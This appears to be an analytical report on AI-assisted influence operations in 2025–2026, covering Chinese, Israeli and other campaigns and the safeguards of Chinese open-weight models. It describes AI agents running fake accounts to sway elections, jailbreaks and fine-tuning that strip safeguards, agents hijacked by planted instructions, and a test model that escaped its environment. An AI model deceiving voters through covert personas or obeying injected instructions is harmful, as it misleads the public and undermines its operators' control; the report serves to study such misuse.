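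The coverage gives just as little basis for calling the campaign state-backed, since none of it reports what tied the accounts to the state, such as payments, staff or shared servers. The technology companies that The Express Tribune lists among the investigators may hold records of the accounts. But the coverage doesn't give the campaign's target, topic or size, so outsiders could not recognize it in a takedown report that included it.

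The officials may not know what effect the campaign had either. Defense One (2025) reports that US intelligence tracked foreign operations before the 2024 election but never assessed how well they worked, because analysts would have had to comb through Americans' social media posts.

Beijing does not appear to have replied, though the Times may have printed a reply that other outlets left out. China's embassy in Washington has responded to similar allegations before. Fortune (2024) reported a statement by its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, about claims that China spreads its message through news websites and social media.

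### "Cyber special operations"

There is much better evidence that people working for the Chinese state run covert campaigns with AI. Some of the best comes from a ChatGPT account that OpenAI banned and linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to polish periodic status reports on what they called "cyber special operations."

In mid-October 2025 the user asked for more. Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, and the user wanted help with a plan to discredit her. The plan had six parts:

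- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi;
- emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, to attack her position on immigration;
- stirring up discontent over the cost of living;
- accusing her of far-right leanings;
- directing anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from China;
- praising conditions in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report, which showed that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered the first five parts of the plan and left out Inner Mongolia.

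It also listed hashtags that OpenAI could search for. One of them, an odd Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", had begun to appear in a small number of posts on X, the art site Pixiv and Blogspot in late October, next to memes about Takaichi and American tariffs. A YouTube channel created on October 27 used it too. In November a more idiomatic version of the phrase spread with the same memes, possibly because someone had corrected the operators' Japanese.

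Hardly anyone saw the operation's content. By late November no video on the YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The posts on X typically drew no response. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably missed some of the activity.

The other status reports described a much larger effort. One claimed that 300 operators worked on influence operations in the user's province alone, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. Together they used thousands of accounts, posting millions of times on Chinese networks and tens of thousands of times on more than 300 foreign platforms. The user referred to over 100 tactics. Operators flooded conversations with irrelevant posts and filed false complaints to get critics' accounts suspended. In one case, they posed as US immigration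 officials to warn a dissident. In another, they forged documents from an American county court to persuade a platform to remove content, but did not complete the attempt.

The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork. They seem to have done most of this work with open-weight models on their own machines. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, Chinese security services already had the kind of model that the Times article describes.

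OpenAI does not report that a model opened accounts, posted or replied without a person, and it describes hundreds of human operators. That puts the operation on the first rung of the ladder of autonomy, with perhaps some automated monitoring. An organization with so many people needs agents less than a small one does, but it can also easily assign a few people to try them.

### How far to trust the status reports

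OpenAI saw what one official typed, and officials who report to their superiors have reason to exaggerate. But these reports also contained bad news. One recorded that the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, less than 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. Someone inventing successes would be unlikely to choose that figure, so it is among the more believable numbers in the case.

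Several of the user's claims also matched publicly visible evidence. The user described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that exposed personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had already found a site with that name in its logo in 2024 and tied it to Spamouflage, the long-running Chinese operation. The user wrote that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023. OpenAI also found five Bluesky accounts, all created on the same day, that impersonated another dissident, Hui Bo.

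The low view counts don't show how much harm the operations did, because while a smear against a prime minister fails if nobody sees it, a campaign to silence one person only has to reach that person. In one update, the user claimed that more than 50 fake accounts had posted hostile comments about a pro-Taiwan user on X, who also received images of terrorism by direct message. Other reports claimed that targets had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify most of this. At the end of November 2025, the pro-Taiwan account was still active, as were those of Hui Bo and of Li Ying, a prominent critic known as Teacher Li. X had restricted Hui's account.

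### The GoLaxy documents

A second set of documents, leaked from inside the company GoLaxy, describes something closer to what the officials told the Times. According to Militarnyi's *Researchers Uncover Chinese Company Using AI for Propaganda*, a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the Beijing company in 2010. Researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee disclosed the leak of internal documents in August 2025, and the next month the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced the release of nearly 400 pages.

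The documents describe what GoLaxy called a "Smart Propaganda System". According to Lawfare's summary, it collects millions of data points a day, uses them to build psychological profiles of people, and generates personas designed to last. Militarnyi calls the part that distributes content on social media "GoPro". Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy used DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model among its tools, and quotes the Vanderbilt researchers' description of content that "adapts in real-time and avoids detection". On paper, the system chooses an audience, builds personas, and writes and posts content. If it worked as described with nobody approving each step, it would come near the third rung.

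Sources differ in how confidently they describe GoLaxy's activity. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, write that the company "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military. Vanderbilt University's *AI, Propaganda and Democracy* (2025), which introduces a podcast with the same two researchers, calls it a state-sponsored company that "is deploying" AI-driven propaganda. The archive's own page, *The GoLaxy Documents*, uses the term "state-aligned". Axios writes more cautiously that GoLaxy "seems to be" using generative AI in operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The cautious descriptions fit the evidence better, because a company's own papers can show what it told clients or colleagues but not whether it was true.

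DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, after both of the operations that the researchers link to GoLaxy. Those operations concerned the Hong Kong protests of 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and Taiwan's election of January 2024. The documents connect these older operations to a newer tool, but neither operation is an example of DeepSeek agents running a campaign.

The researchers also found that GoLaxy had profiled American political figures, and estimated that it was probably monitoring thousands of right-wing influencers as well as journalists. Such files would help in planning a campaign in the United States, but they would also be useful for ordinary intelligence work, so they don't show that a campaign followed.

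GoLaxy denied the allegations to The New York Times in August 2025. According to Militarnyi, it altered its website after the newspaper exposed the company. It may have had something to hide, or it may simply have disliked the attention.

If the documents are genuine, they show that GoLaxy, a Chinese company with state ties, had designed a largely automated propaganda system, and had an open-weight model to use in it, about a year before the Times article. That makes the officials' claim easier to believe. But it doesn't connect GoLaxy to the campaign the officials described, and none of the coverage mentions the company.

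### From sales pitch to observed operation

To show that an operation took place, an investigator has to find its accounts or posts and tie them to the people behind it. A plan or sales document isn't enough, because the plan may not have been carried out and the company may have exaggerated what it could do. OpenAI was able to make the link in the Takaichi case because the status report contained a rare hashtag that it could look up. For GoLaxy, the equivalent evidence would be a set of accounts on X or Facebook whose personas or posts match the documents.

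Sales claims are sometimes true. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a China-linked operation that used ChatGPT to produce what looked like marketing material. The material advertised "fake social media campaigns and social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources", and OpenAI found that this matched the operation's online activity. But such a match confirms only that the activity took place, not that it was automated. A firm that advertises autonomous agents could still have employees posting by hand.

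The Chinese operations that investigators observed in 2026 look more ordinary than GoLaxy's design. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT in Chinese for posts that criticized data centers in the United States and sounded like Americans from various backgrounds. The posts then appeared on several platforms. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes another group that asked ChatGPT to produce short comments and political cartoons, edit work reports, and help design systems for monitoring social media. The research company Graphika found a network of websites that impersonated major news organizations to promote pro-China stories, according to the Miami Herald's *How Chinese Agents Posed as American Media*.

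In both of OpenAI's cases, people asked a model for content, which is again the first rung of automation. But OpenAI can only see how its own models are used, and an operator with a working agent on a downloaded model would have little reason to use ChatGPT. Evidence from the platforms doesn't have this limitation. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* estimated that X had 5,000 to 11,000 active inauthentic Chinese accounts, and found no wide use of agents to create new ones.

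### No Chinese case in Meta's August report

If the Chinese campaign ran on Facebook or Instagram, Meta was well placed to see part of it. Meta's August report covers influence operations from Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, but none from China. Chinese companies appear only in the chapter on surveillance-for-hire, where Meta reports acting against two firms that specialize in intercepting network traffic.

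Meta has named China before. In 2023 it attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. The Record's *Meta says it disrupted influence operations linked to China, Iran, Romania* covers a later network that targeted Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan with fake profiles, some of them probably using AI-generated photos. Meta also includes small networks in its case studies, such as the Iranian one, which had only 35 accounts. Most likely, by August Meta had either not found a Chinese network of this kind or not gathered enough evidence to attribute one publicly.

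That is some evidence against a large Chinese campaign on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026. It is no evidence about X or TikTok, and very little about July to September, because the report mainly covers earlier months. "Recent months" in The Express Tribune's summary could include that period. Meta may also have withheld a case during an investigation, and it does not claim to describe every network it removes. Its next report, which should cover the second half of 2026, would be the first obvious place for a later Chinese network to appear.

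## The Israeli companies and the claim of defensive research

IntelEye has admitted that its agents ran fake accounts, so the dispute is mostly about whether the work was an influence campaign or, as co-founder Maor Sellek maintains, defensive research.

### IntelEye and its business

Sellek and Ziv Haba, the other co-founder, came from NSO Group. The US government blacklisted NSO after revelations that its Pegasus spyware had enabled human rights abuses, according to The Intercept (2024). Haba was working on IntelEye in September 2022, while still at NSO, and the company officially launched in June 2023.

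IntelEye monitors the "dark web", the part of the internet reachable only with special software. Sellek told The Intercept that the company assists police and other law enforcement agencies in Israel and abroad. Its best-known case concerned Gaza Now, a Hamas-aligned Telegram channel that grew from 340,000 subscribers to nearly 1.9 million after the October 7, 2023 attack. Company officials told the newspaper Israel Hayom that they had identified two brothers behind the channel and traced them to Gaza and Austria. The work reportedly led to the killing of one brother and a police search of the other's home.

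Parts of that story were wrong. Israel Hayom reported that the brother in Austria was under arrest and that the channel had shut down. Prosecutors in Linz told The Intercept that there had been no arrest, and the channel still had hundreds of thousands of followers. The mistakes may have been Israel Hayom's, but the founders also gave conflicting accounts of the role of Shalev Hulio, NSO's former chief executive. Haba called Hulio an investor in IntelEye, whereas Sellek said that Hulio held no shares and declined to explain the difference. These discrepancies don't directly concern the agents, but they are a reason to want evidence beyond the company's own claims about them.

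The business is consistent with either side of the dispute. A company that helps police find hidden account holders has good reason to study how agents behave. It could also use many believable fake accounts, for example to join closed groups and watch suspects.

### Ten thousand accounts, about a thousand working

Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu faced a tight election on October 27. IntelEye's agents published content for and against him, according to The Jerusalem Post.

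The outlets' differing figures for the size of the campaign are compatible. Sellek said that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. The Express Tribune, which writes that agents controlled "thousands" of accounts, may be counting all the accounts they were given. The Jerusalem Post and Adelson give the number that worked, which is the better measure of the campaign because only accounts that could post could influence anyone.

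"Operational" is still vague. It could mean that the same 1,000 accounts were active throughout, or that about 1,000 were active at any one time, with new ones from the stock replacing those that the platforms closed. In the second case, more than 1,000 accounts posted at some point.

It is also unclear why 9,000 accounts failed. The sellers may have delivered dead accounts, the platforms may have locked them when someone logged in from an unfamiliar device, or the platforms may have caught the agents after they started posting. The failures are evidence of how well agents avoid detection only if the last explanation is correct.

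People bought the accounts and presumably chose the election as the subject, while the agents posted and commented. That places the campaign on the second rung of the ladder of autonomy, or higher if the agents also coordinated the accounts and measured the results. The only evidence of its effect is Sellek's remark that the comments were not very successful, which came without any count of views or replies.

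### Research, product trial or paid job

Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and told the Times that the company's work with DeepSeek was "for defensive research and testing". Sellek said the aim was to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to get better at detecting such misuse.

The best evidence for this is that the agents took both sides, since a party paying for support would hardly want comments attacking its own candidate. But the coverage doesn't give the proportion of comments on each side, which matters. Someone trying to inflame an argument might also post on both sides, as might a company demonstrating its software to customers.

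The number of accounts is harder to reconcile with a purely defensive purpose. A researcher can test whether a model will write deceptive political comments without any accounts, and a few dozen would be enough to test whether Instagram detects an agent. Coordination is harder to study on a small scale, so a larger network has some research value, and IntelEye may have expected most of its purchases to fail. Even so, 10,000 accounts looks more like an order for a working operation than for research.

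Sellek talked about whether the comments increased engagement, which also fits a product trial better than a study of detection. A customer would want to know about engagement, whereas a study of detection would record how many accounts the platforms found, how quickly, and what gave them away. But a researcher estimating the danger would also want to know about engagement, and Sellek may have told the newspaper more than it printed.

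There is less evidence of a paid job. The coverage reports no client, no payment and no party that clearly benefited. The main evidence for a paid job is the subject matter, since Israeli politicians had an obvious reason to buy help in a close race.

The purposes can overlap. Anthropic describes a hacker who claimed to have collected "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws, from two companies the hacker had broken into and extorted. Nobody accuses IntelEye of anything like that, but a company could use one experiment to improve its detection tools and later sell the agents, because the software would be the same. The published facts best fit an in-house trial with both purposes, which would explain the large purchase, the comments on both sides and the lack of a known client.

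IntelEye could settle much of this by releasing its records.

| Record | Defensive research | Product trial | Paid job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices for the accounts | Charged to a research budget | Charged to product development | Passed on to a client |
| Instructions to the agents | Vary the tactics to see which ones platforms catch | Get as much engagement as possible | Promote or attack particular people |
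| Posts the agents commented on | Chosen by a sampling plan | Whatever makes a good demonstration | Mostly those of a client or its rivals |
| What came out of it | Findings or detection tools shared with platforms | A sales presentation | Progress reports to a client |

The dates on these records would matter as much as their content. A research plan or a warning to a platform would strongly support Sellek's account if it predated the newspaper's inquiries, but would be weak evidence if it was written afterwards. The social media companies could check the third row without IntelEye's help, because they can see where the accounts commented.

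Defensive research usually produces something that other defenders can use. Anthropic publishes case studies of misuse, and Meta posts technical indicators from the networks it removes. As far as the coverage shows, IntelEye had published no findings and had not told the platforms about its accounts.

The Turkish firm behind the platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-84005, also presented itself as defensive. Because the firm used Claude, Anthropic could compare that description with what the firm asked the model to do. No provider could do the same for IntelEye, which used an open-weight model. The Turkish case shows that a firm's description of itself is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that Sellek's explanation is false.

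### Testing on voters

Even if Sellek's account is entirely true, IntelEye put about 1,000 fake accounts into a national election debate, among people who did not know they were part of a test.

There is a serious case for live testing. Researchers can't learn in a laboratory whether a platform's defenses will detect agents amid the traffic of millions of real users, and warning those users would spoil the result. Hostile governments don't ask permission either, so defenders who never experiment can learn only from real attacks. Attackers and defenders often use the same tools, which is why Meta allows defensive uses of its AI models. The harm to any one person is also small, perhaps a misleading comment or two in a feed that already has many. Academics have also run field experiments on users without their knowledge.

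This sort of work is usually modeled on the security test, in which a company hires people to break into its systems, so the testers have the owner's permission. IntelEye was testing systems that belong to social media companies, and nothing in the coverage suggests that it asked them. Good intentions would not obviously excuse the accounts under Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior either. IntelEye also sent its agents onto real websites on purpose, while Meta, in its August report, treats a much smaller, accidental escape from a test environment as a fault. A misconfiguration had let an unreleased Meta model interact with a real website during a security evaluation, and the company disclosed and addressed the problem.

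An election also makes the harm harder to repair. Researchers can explain a deception to volunteers afterwards, but they can't find everyone who scrolled past a comment. Posting on both sides doesn't solve this, because the comments for Netanyahu and those against him may have reached different people. Undeclared test accounts also hinder anyone looking for real operations. *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026) reports that the watchdog FakeReporter found more than 100 AI-generated profiles promoting the far-right party Otzma Yehudit. Investigators like these would have had to distinguish such profiles from IntelEye's. Finally, buying 10,000 accounts funds the trade that supplies covert campaigns.

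IntelEye's choice of political content is the hardest part to defend. Comments about football or cooking would have tested the platforms' detection nearly as well. A model may refuse to write political content, and platforms may filter it differently, but IntelEye could have tested the refusals offline and the filtering after the election or with a platform's agreement.

A live test could be justified if the platform agreed to it, the number of accounts was small, the subject was harmless and the researchers published the results. IntelEye's test used too many accounts and its subject was not harmless, and there is no sign that it met the other two conditions.

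### The second company and Meta's Israeli case

The Express Tribune attributes the second Israeli campaign to a private company it does not name. IsraelInfo names neither firm, but it reports that the Times article mentioned Israel's appearance in Meta's latest threat report. The Israeli network in that report is therefore the obvious case to compare.

The companies may be owned independently of the state, as IsraelInfo writes, but their ownership doesn't show who their clients were. In 2024, CyberScoop cited a Times report that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had put at least $2 million into an operation aimed at North American audiences and hired STOIC, a political marketing firm, to run it. CyberScoop notes that using commercial firms allows governments to deny involvement.

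Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, which it linked to individuals in Israel. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram and 32,500 followed its pages. Meta considers it an influence-for-hire operation that probably served several clients. The network posted partisan content in Togo and Gabon, criticized the governments of Iran and Angola, and spread anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim messages in France, Britain and Australia. Before the French municipal elections of March 2026, it created brands to attack candidates. It also aimed a small cluster of bots at the New York mayoral campaign.

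The operators called their method "Mother-Child". The main accounts, presumably the "mothers", posed as local news sources, religious organizations, civic groups or activists. Clusters of cruder fake accounts commented on their posts. Software used an AI platform's API to generate comments that suited each post. Social media sites tend to show people more of what others engage with, so the comments could bring the main accounts a larger audience without advertising. The network spent only about $100 on ads.

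The Instagram accounts averaged about 240 followers each, but the main accounts probably had most of them, since the others existed to comment. Meta doesn't estimate how many of the followers were real people.

This is the clearest published case of automated commenting among the networks in Meta's report, but the campaign did not run itself. Meta writes that such systems work "with minimal human intervention per unit of output". The Jerusalem Post dropped the last four words from its quotation, which changed the meaning. Someone who spends a morning setting up 10,000 comments has intervened little per comment but has still decided what the campaign will promote. Meta does not report that AI chose the targets or managed the brands, so the operation belongs on the second rung.

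The network was probably not IntelEye's, since Israel is not among the eight target countries Meta lists. However, the number of Instagram accounts is close to Sellek's figure, and both operations used comments to boost engagement.

A better match is BlackCore, an obscure influence-for-hire firm. Reuters' *France probing if shadowy Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in municipal elections* (2026) cited three sources who said French authorities were examining its possible role in a smear campaign. The campaign used deceptive websites and social media accounts to accuse three candidates of the left-wing party France Unbowed of crimes. According to the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report*, a summary of findings by the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, four of the websites shared technical features. Suspicious accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook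 amplified them.

Several pieces of evidence connect BlackCore to Meta's network:

- Meta told Reuters that it had removed a network that originated in Israel and "primarily targeted France", as TRT World reported.
- Reuters saw BlackCore documents that claimed credit for a 14-week operation for an African government. When Reuters asked Meta about that operation, Meta tied the network behind it to the French campaign, according to ThePrint.
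- The French agency also suspects BlackCore of meddling in New York and Scotland, and Meta's network targeted both New York and Britain. L'Orient Today describes negative comments from accounts that appeared to be AI-generated bots.

Together these make it likely that BlackCore ran at least part of the network in Meta's August report, though Meta has named no company. The network criticized Angola's government, yet the Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026), from a research group at the University of Toronto, found that BlackCore had trained government employees in Angola and that the program included launching a supervised influence operation. The training and the network could have been separate jobs for different clients, or Meta may have been describing another firm's work. The training also suggests that BlackCore's clients expected to need people who knew how to run an operation.

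It is still unclear who owns BlackCore and who paid it. Reuters could not find the company in Israeli corporate records or verify where it was based. BlackCore removed its online presence after Reuters contacted it and did not answer requests for comment, whereas Sellek defended IntelEye's work under his own name. France asked Israel to help identify the client behind the campaign, according to RBC-Ukraine. The Israeli embassy in Paris replied that Israel had no intention of interfering in French politics.

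Identifying BlackCore as the second company in the Times article would be a further inference. Neither The Express Tribune nor IsraelInfo makes that connection, and the Citizen Lab published its note the day before the article appeared. The article concerned Chinese open-weight models, while Meta mentions only "one AI-platform's API". That would fit the article if the platform offers Chinese models, but not if it hosts an American one.

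## Chinese open-weight models as the engine of the campaigns

The Israeli network that Meta identified got its comments through an AI platform's API, so the platform could in principle have cut it off. The operators in the Times article supposedly couldn't be cut off this way, because they used Chinese open-weight models. How much this mattered depends on what a downloaded model allows that a hosted one doesn't, and on whether the campaigns needed it.

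### What changes when an operator downloads a model

An operator can download a model's weights from a public site such as Hugging Face without opening an account with the developer. An Iranian user therefore doesn't need the VPNs and foreign phone numbers that state institutions used for access to Claude. The operator loads the weights onto their own or rented computers and connects the agent software to the model.

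From then on, the requests and answers stay on those computers, where no technology company can "pull the plug", as Adelson puts it. If users find a way around a hosted model's refusals, the provider can try to close it for everyone, but a developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore considers the open release of a dangerous model a persistent and irreversible risk.

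Downloading a model also removes some of its safeguards. Filters that block requests or answers run on the provider's system, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them. Safety training is part of the weights, but an operator can undo it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for a recent Chinese model. The officials told the Times that operators had removed safeguards in at least some of the campaigns.

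A provider usually charges by use, so every comment adds to the bill, but an operator that runs the model on its own computers pays mainly for the hardware, whether it posts a hundred comments or a million. That favors large campaigns that run for months, but it doesn't make every campaign cheaper. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US standards agency NIST, compared prices in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

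None of these advantages applies if the operator uses an open-weight model on someone else's system. DeepSeek offers its own hosted service, and other companies rent out access to its models. It's unclear from the coverage whether IntelEye downloaded DeepSeek or used a service. If it used a service, the company running it could have monitored the work and stopped it.

DeepSeek is also the only model anyone has confirmed, and only for IntelEye, so the models behind the other three campaigns are still unknown. The Jerusalem Post doesn't specify which version IntelEye used, and DeepSeek's versions differ considerably in ability.

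### How readily the models comply

IntelEye's co-founder spoke of models with "insufficient safeguards", and CAISI's measurements of DeepSeek fit that description. In 2025 CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so it tested what an operator would have after downloading them. In one test, CAISI combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of these requests, and the American reference models answered 8%. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the difference may come more from how the developers trained their models than from openness.

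Three evaluations from 2026 cover newer models. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, evaluates DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* examines a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, covers a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer.

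| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (2025) | Overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Answered 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Harmful requests made directly | Refused all |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Harmful requests from low-skill attackers who tried to get past the safeguards | Safeguards failed 98–100% of the time |
| GLM-5.2 | 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
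| GLM-5.2 | 10 tasks of developing software attacks as an agent | Refused none |
| Kimi K3 | Developing attacks and breaking into a simulated network as an agent | Safeguards did not prevent the attempts |

The two GLM-5.2 results are the most useful for judging influence operations. The model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose. It never refused when it worked as an agent on technical tasks without such a statement, although each task allowed up to 300 messages. Most steps in an influence operation, such as writing a comment about rents in a student's voice, filling in a sign-up form or choosing a profile picture, look more innocent than building a software attack. These steps would rarely trigger safeguards, so removing the safeguards may have helped the operators less than the coverage implies.

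That is an inference, because none of these tests asked a model to run fake accounts or deceive voters. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. It treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested the model only with its training intact.

The models' Chinese origin probably had little influence on what the agents wrote. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese but only 7% in English. An operator writing for Americans would have to ask for propaganda explicitly, as with any other model.

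### How well they work as agents

The Kimi K3 evaluation gives the clearest numbers on what an open-weight model can do as an agent. Testers told the model to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. The later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so an agent that stops at step 17 has done less than half of the work.

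Opening and running a social media account takes far less skill than breaking into a company's network, so a model that can sometimes finish the network attack can probably handle the accounts. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the agent. Social media companies do look for fake accounts, so the test can't show how long an agent's accounts would last.

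Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights in late July. The Iranian network that Meta removed was active mainly in the first half of the year, so if agents ran it, they probably used older, weaker models.

Outside the laboratory, an attacker hacked several South Korean banks in early autumn 2026, according to public reports cited by the House committee. The attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The case makes it more credible that operators were using DeepSeek agents in the same months, though it involved hacking rather than propaganda.

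DeepSeek agents are vulnerable to hijacking, which could also cause problems for their operators. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. Some hijacked agents gave away login details. An agent that reads strangers' replies on X would be exposed to the same kind of attack. In 2026, however, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried against GLM-5.2 succeeded.

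### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but the size of the gap depends on the date and the skill tested. CAISI (2026) estimated the overall gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For hacking, Clark (2026) relays UK AISI's figures in *Import AI 465*, and the House Homeland Security Committee's report includes a comparison from September.

| Date | Open-weight model | Skill | Estimated gap |
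|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months (CAISI) |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months (CAISI) |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months (UK AISI) |
| September 2026 | Zhipu's newest model | Hacking | About 5 months (House committee) |

The gap in general capability seems to have narrowed between April and June, although two models are too few to establish a trend. In hacking, UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The House committee wrote in November 2026 that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. It cited Zhipu's newest model, which an American developer reported in September was about as good at building attacks as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month lag is only slightly shorter than six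 months.

The remaining gap hardly matters for influence operations. The campaigns in the Times article relied on memes and short comments, which models could write well before 2026. Operating the accounts takes more skill, but models had much of that skill by the autumn of 2025. That November, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used the company's hosted models to carry out autonomous attacks. In UK AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked between two American models released in August and November 2025. The officials' timing is therefore plausible, since by the spring of 2026 an operator could probably download an agent model roughly as good as those American companies had offered a few months earlier.

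### Whether the campaigns needed open weights

The operators of many documented campaigns used hosted models. They include the Israeli network that Meta identified and the Russian, Bangladeshi and Iranian users whom OpenAI and Anthropic banned. Hosted models can also support highly autonomous operations. In one theft of data from about 200 organizations, AI agents using Claude did nearly all of the work, according to Anthropic. Another group of hackers had no account of its own but stole a key for an AI service from a victim's software supplier and used it for roughly three weeks.

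So open weights were not necessary for campaigns like those the officials described, but they may still have made the campaigns harder to notice and stop. Every hosted operation in Anthropic's report ended with a ban on at least the accounts involved, and gave investigators a record of what the user had asked for. An operator who downloads a model doesn't risk a ban or leave that record with a provider. ChatGPT's refusal didn't stop the Chinese operation against Sanae Takaichi, but the public knows about the plan only because the user typed it into a hosted model.

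Researchers can't tell from published cases whether influence campaigns use open-weight models more or less often than hosted ones, because AI companies can report only on the use of their own models. No company can publish a misuse report on downloaded copies of DeepSeek. Social media companies see the accounts and posts, but usually not the model that produced them. Most of the evidence of open-weight models in influence operations has come from IntelEye's statement to a newspaper, the Chinese official's status reports and GoLaxy's leaked documents.

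A fair test would compare how long similar campaigns lasted on open-weight and closed models, and how many people they needed. Nobody appears to have published one. On current evidence, open weights probably gave the operators secrecy and some independence, while agent software and language models in general enabled them to run the accounts.

### The debate over open releases

American officials object to Chinese models mostly for reasons unrelated to influence operations. One is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, called covert distillation on an industrial scale "unacceptable" in July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", referring to a US list of companies subject to export restrictions. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight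 AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports both statements. Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distillation. The other main objection is dependence. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The strongest argument for restricting releases is that they are irreversible. A government that wrongly holds back a harmless model can change its mind later, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that users can probably remove the guardrails of every open-weight model, which would make the developer's precautions temporary at best. UK AISI adds that the gap between closed and open models gives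 defenders time to prepare. Even a few months' delay could be valuable if they used it to fix vulnerable software.

The measures proposed in Washington would do little about foreign influence operations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a House committee made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work, evaluating those models systematically and building an American open-weight alternative. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. These measures might protect American companies that use AI, but they would not stop someone in Tehran or Tel Aviv from downloading DeepSeek, and a good American open-weight model would give that person another option.

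Beijing has more power over new Chinese releases, and Uren reports that it is considering export controls that could cover them. But the developers have commercial reasons to keep publishing. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models." Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) gives this shortage as another reason to publish the weights, since other companies can then run the model on their own machines. The explanation is Krywko's, as Moonshot did not respond to questions.

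Some critics of open releases have commercial interests too. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which competes with open-weight models, described a world dominated by them as "a dystopian hellscape". Uren cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. These interests don't refute the objection that open releases can't be undone. UK AISI, which doesn't sell models, also makes that objection.

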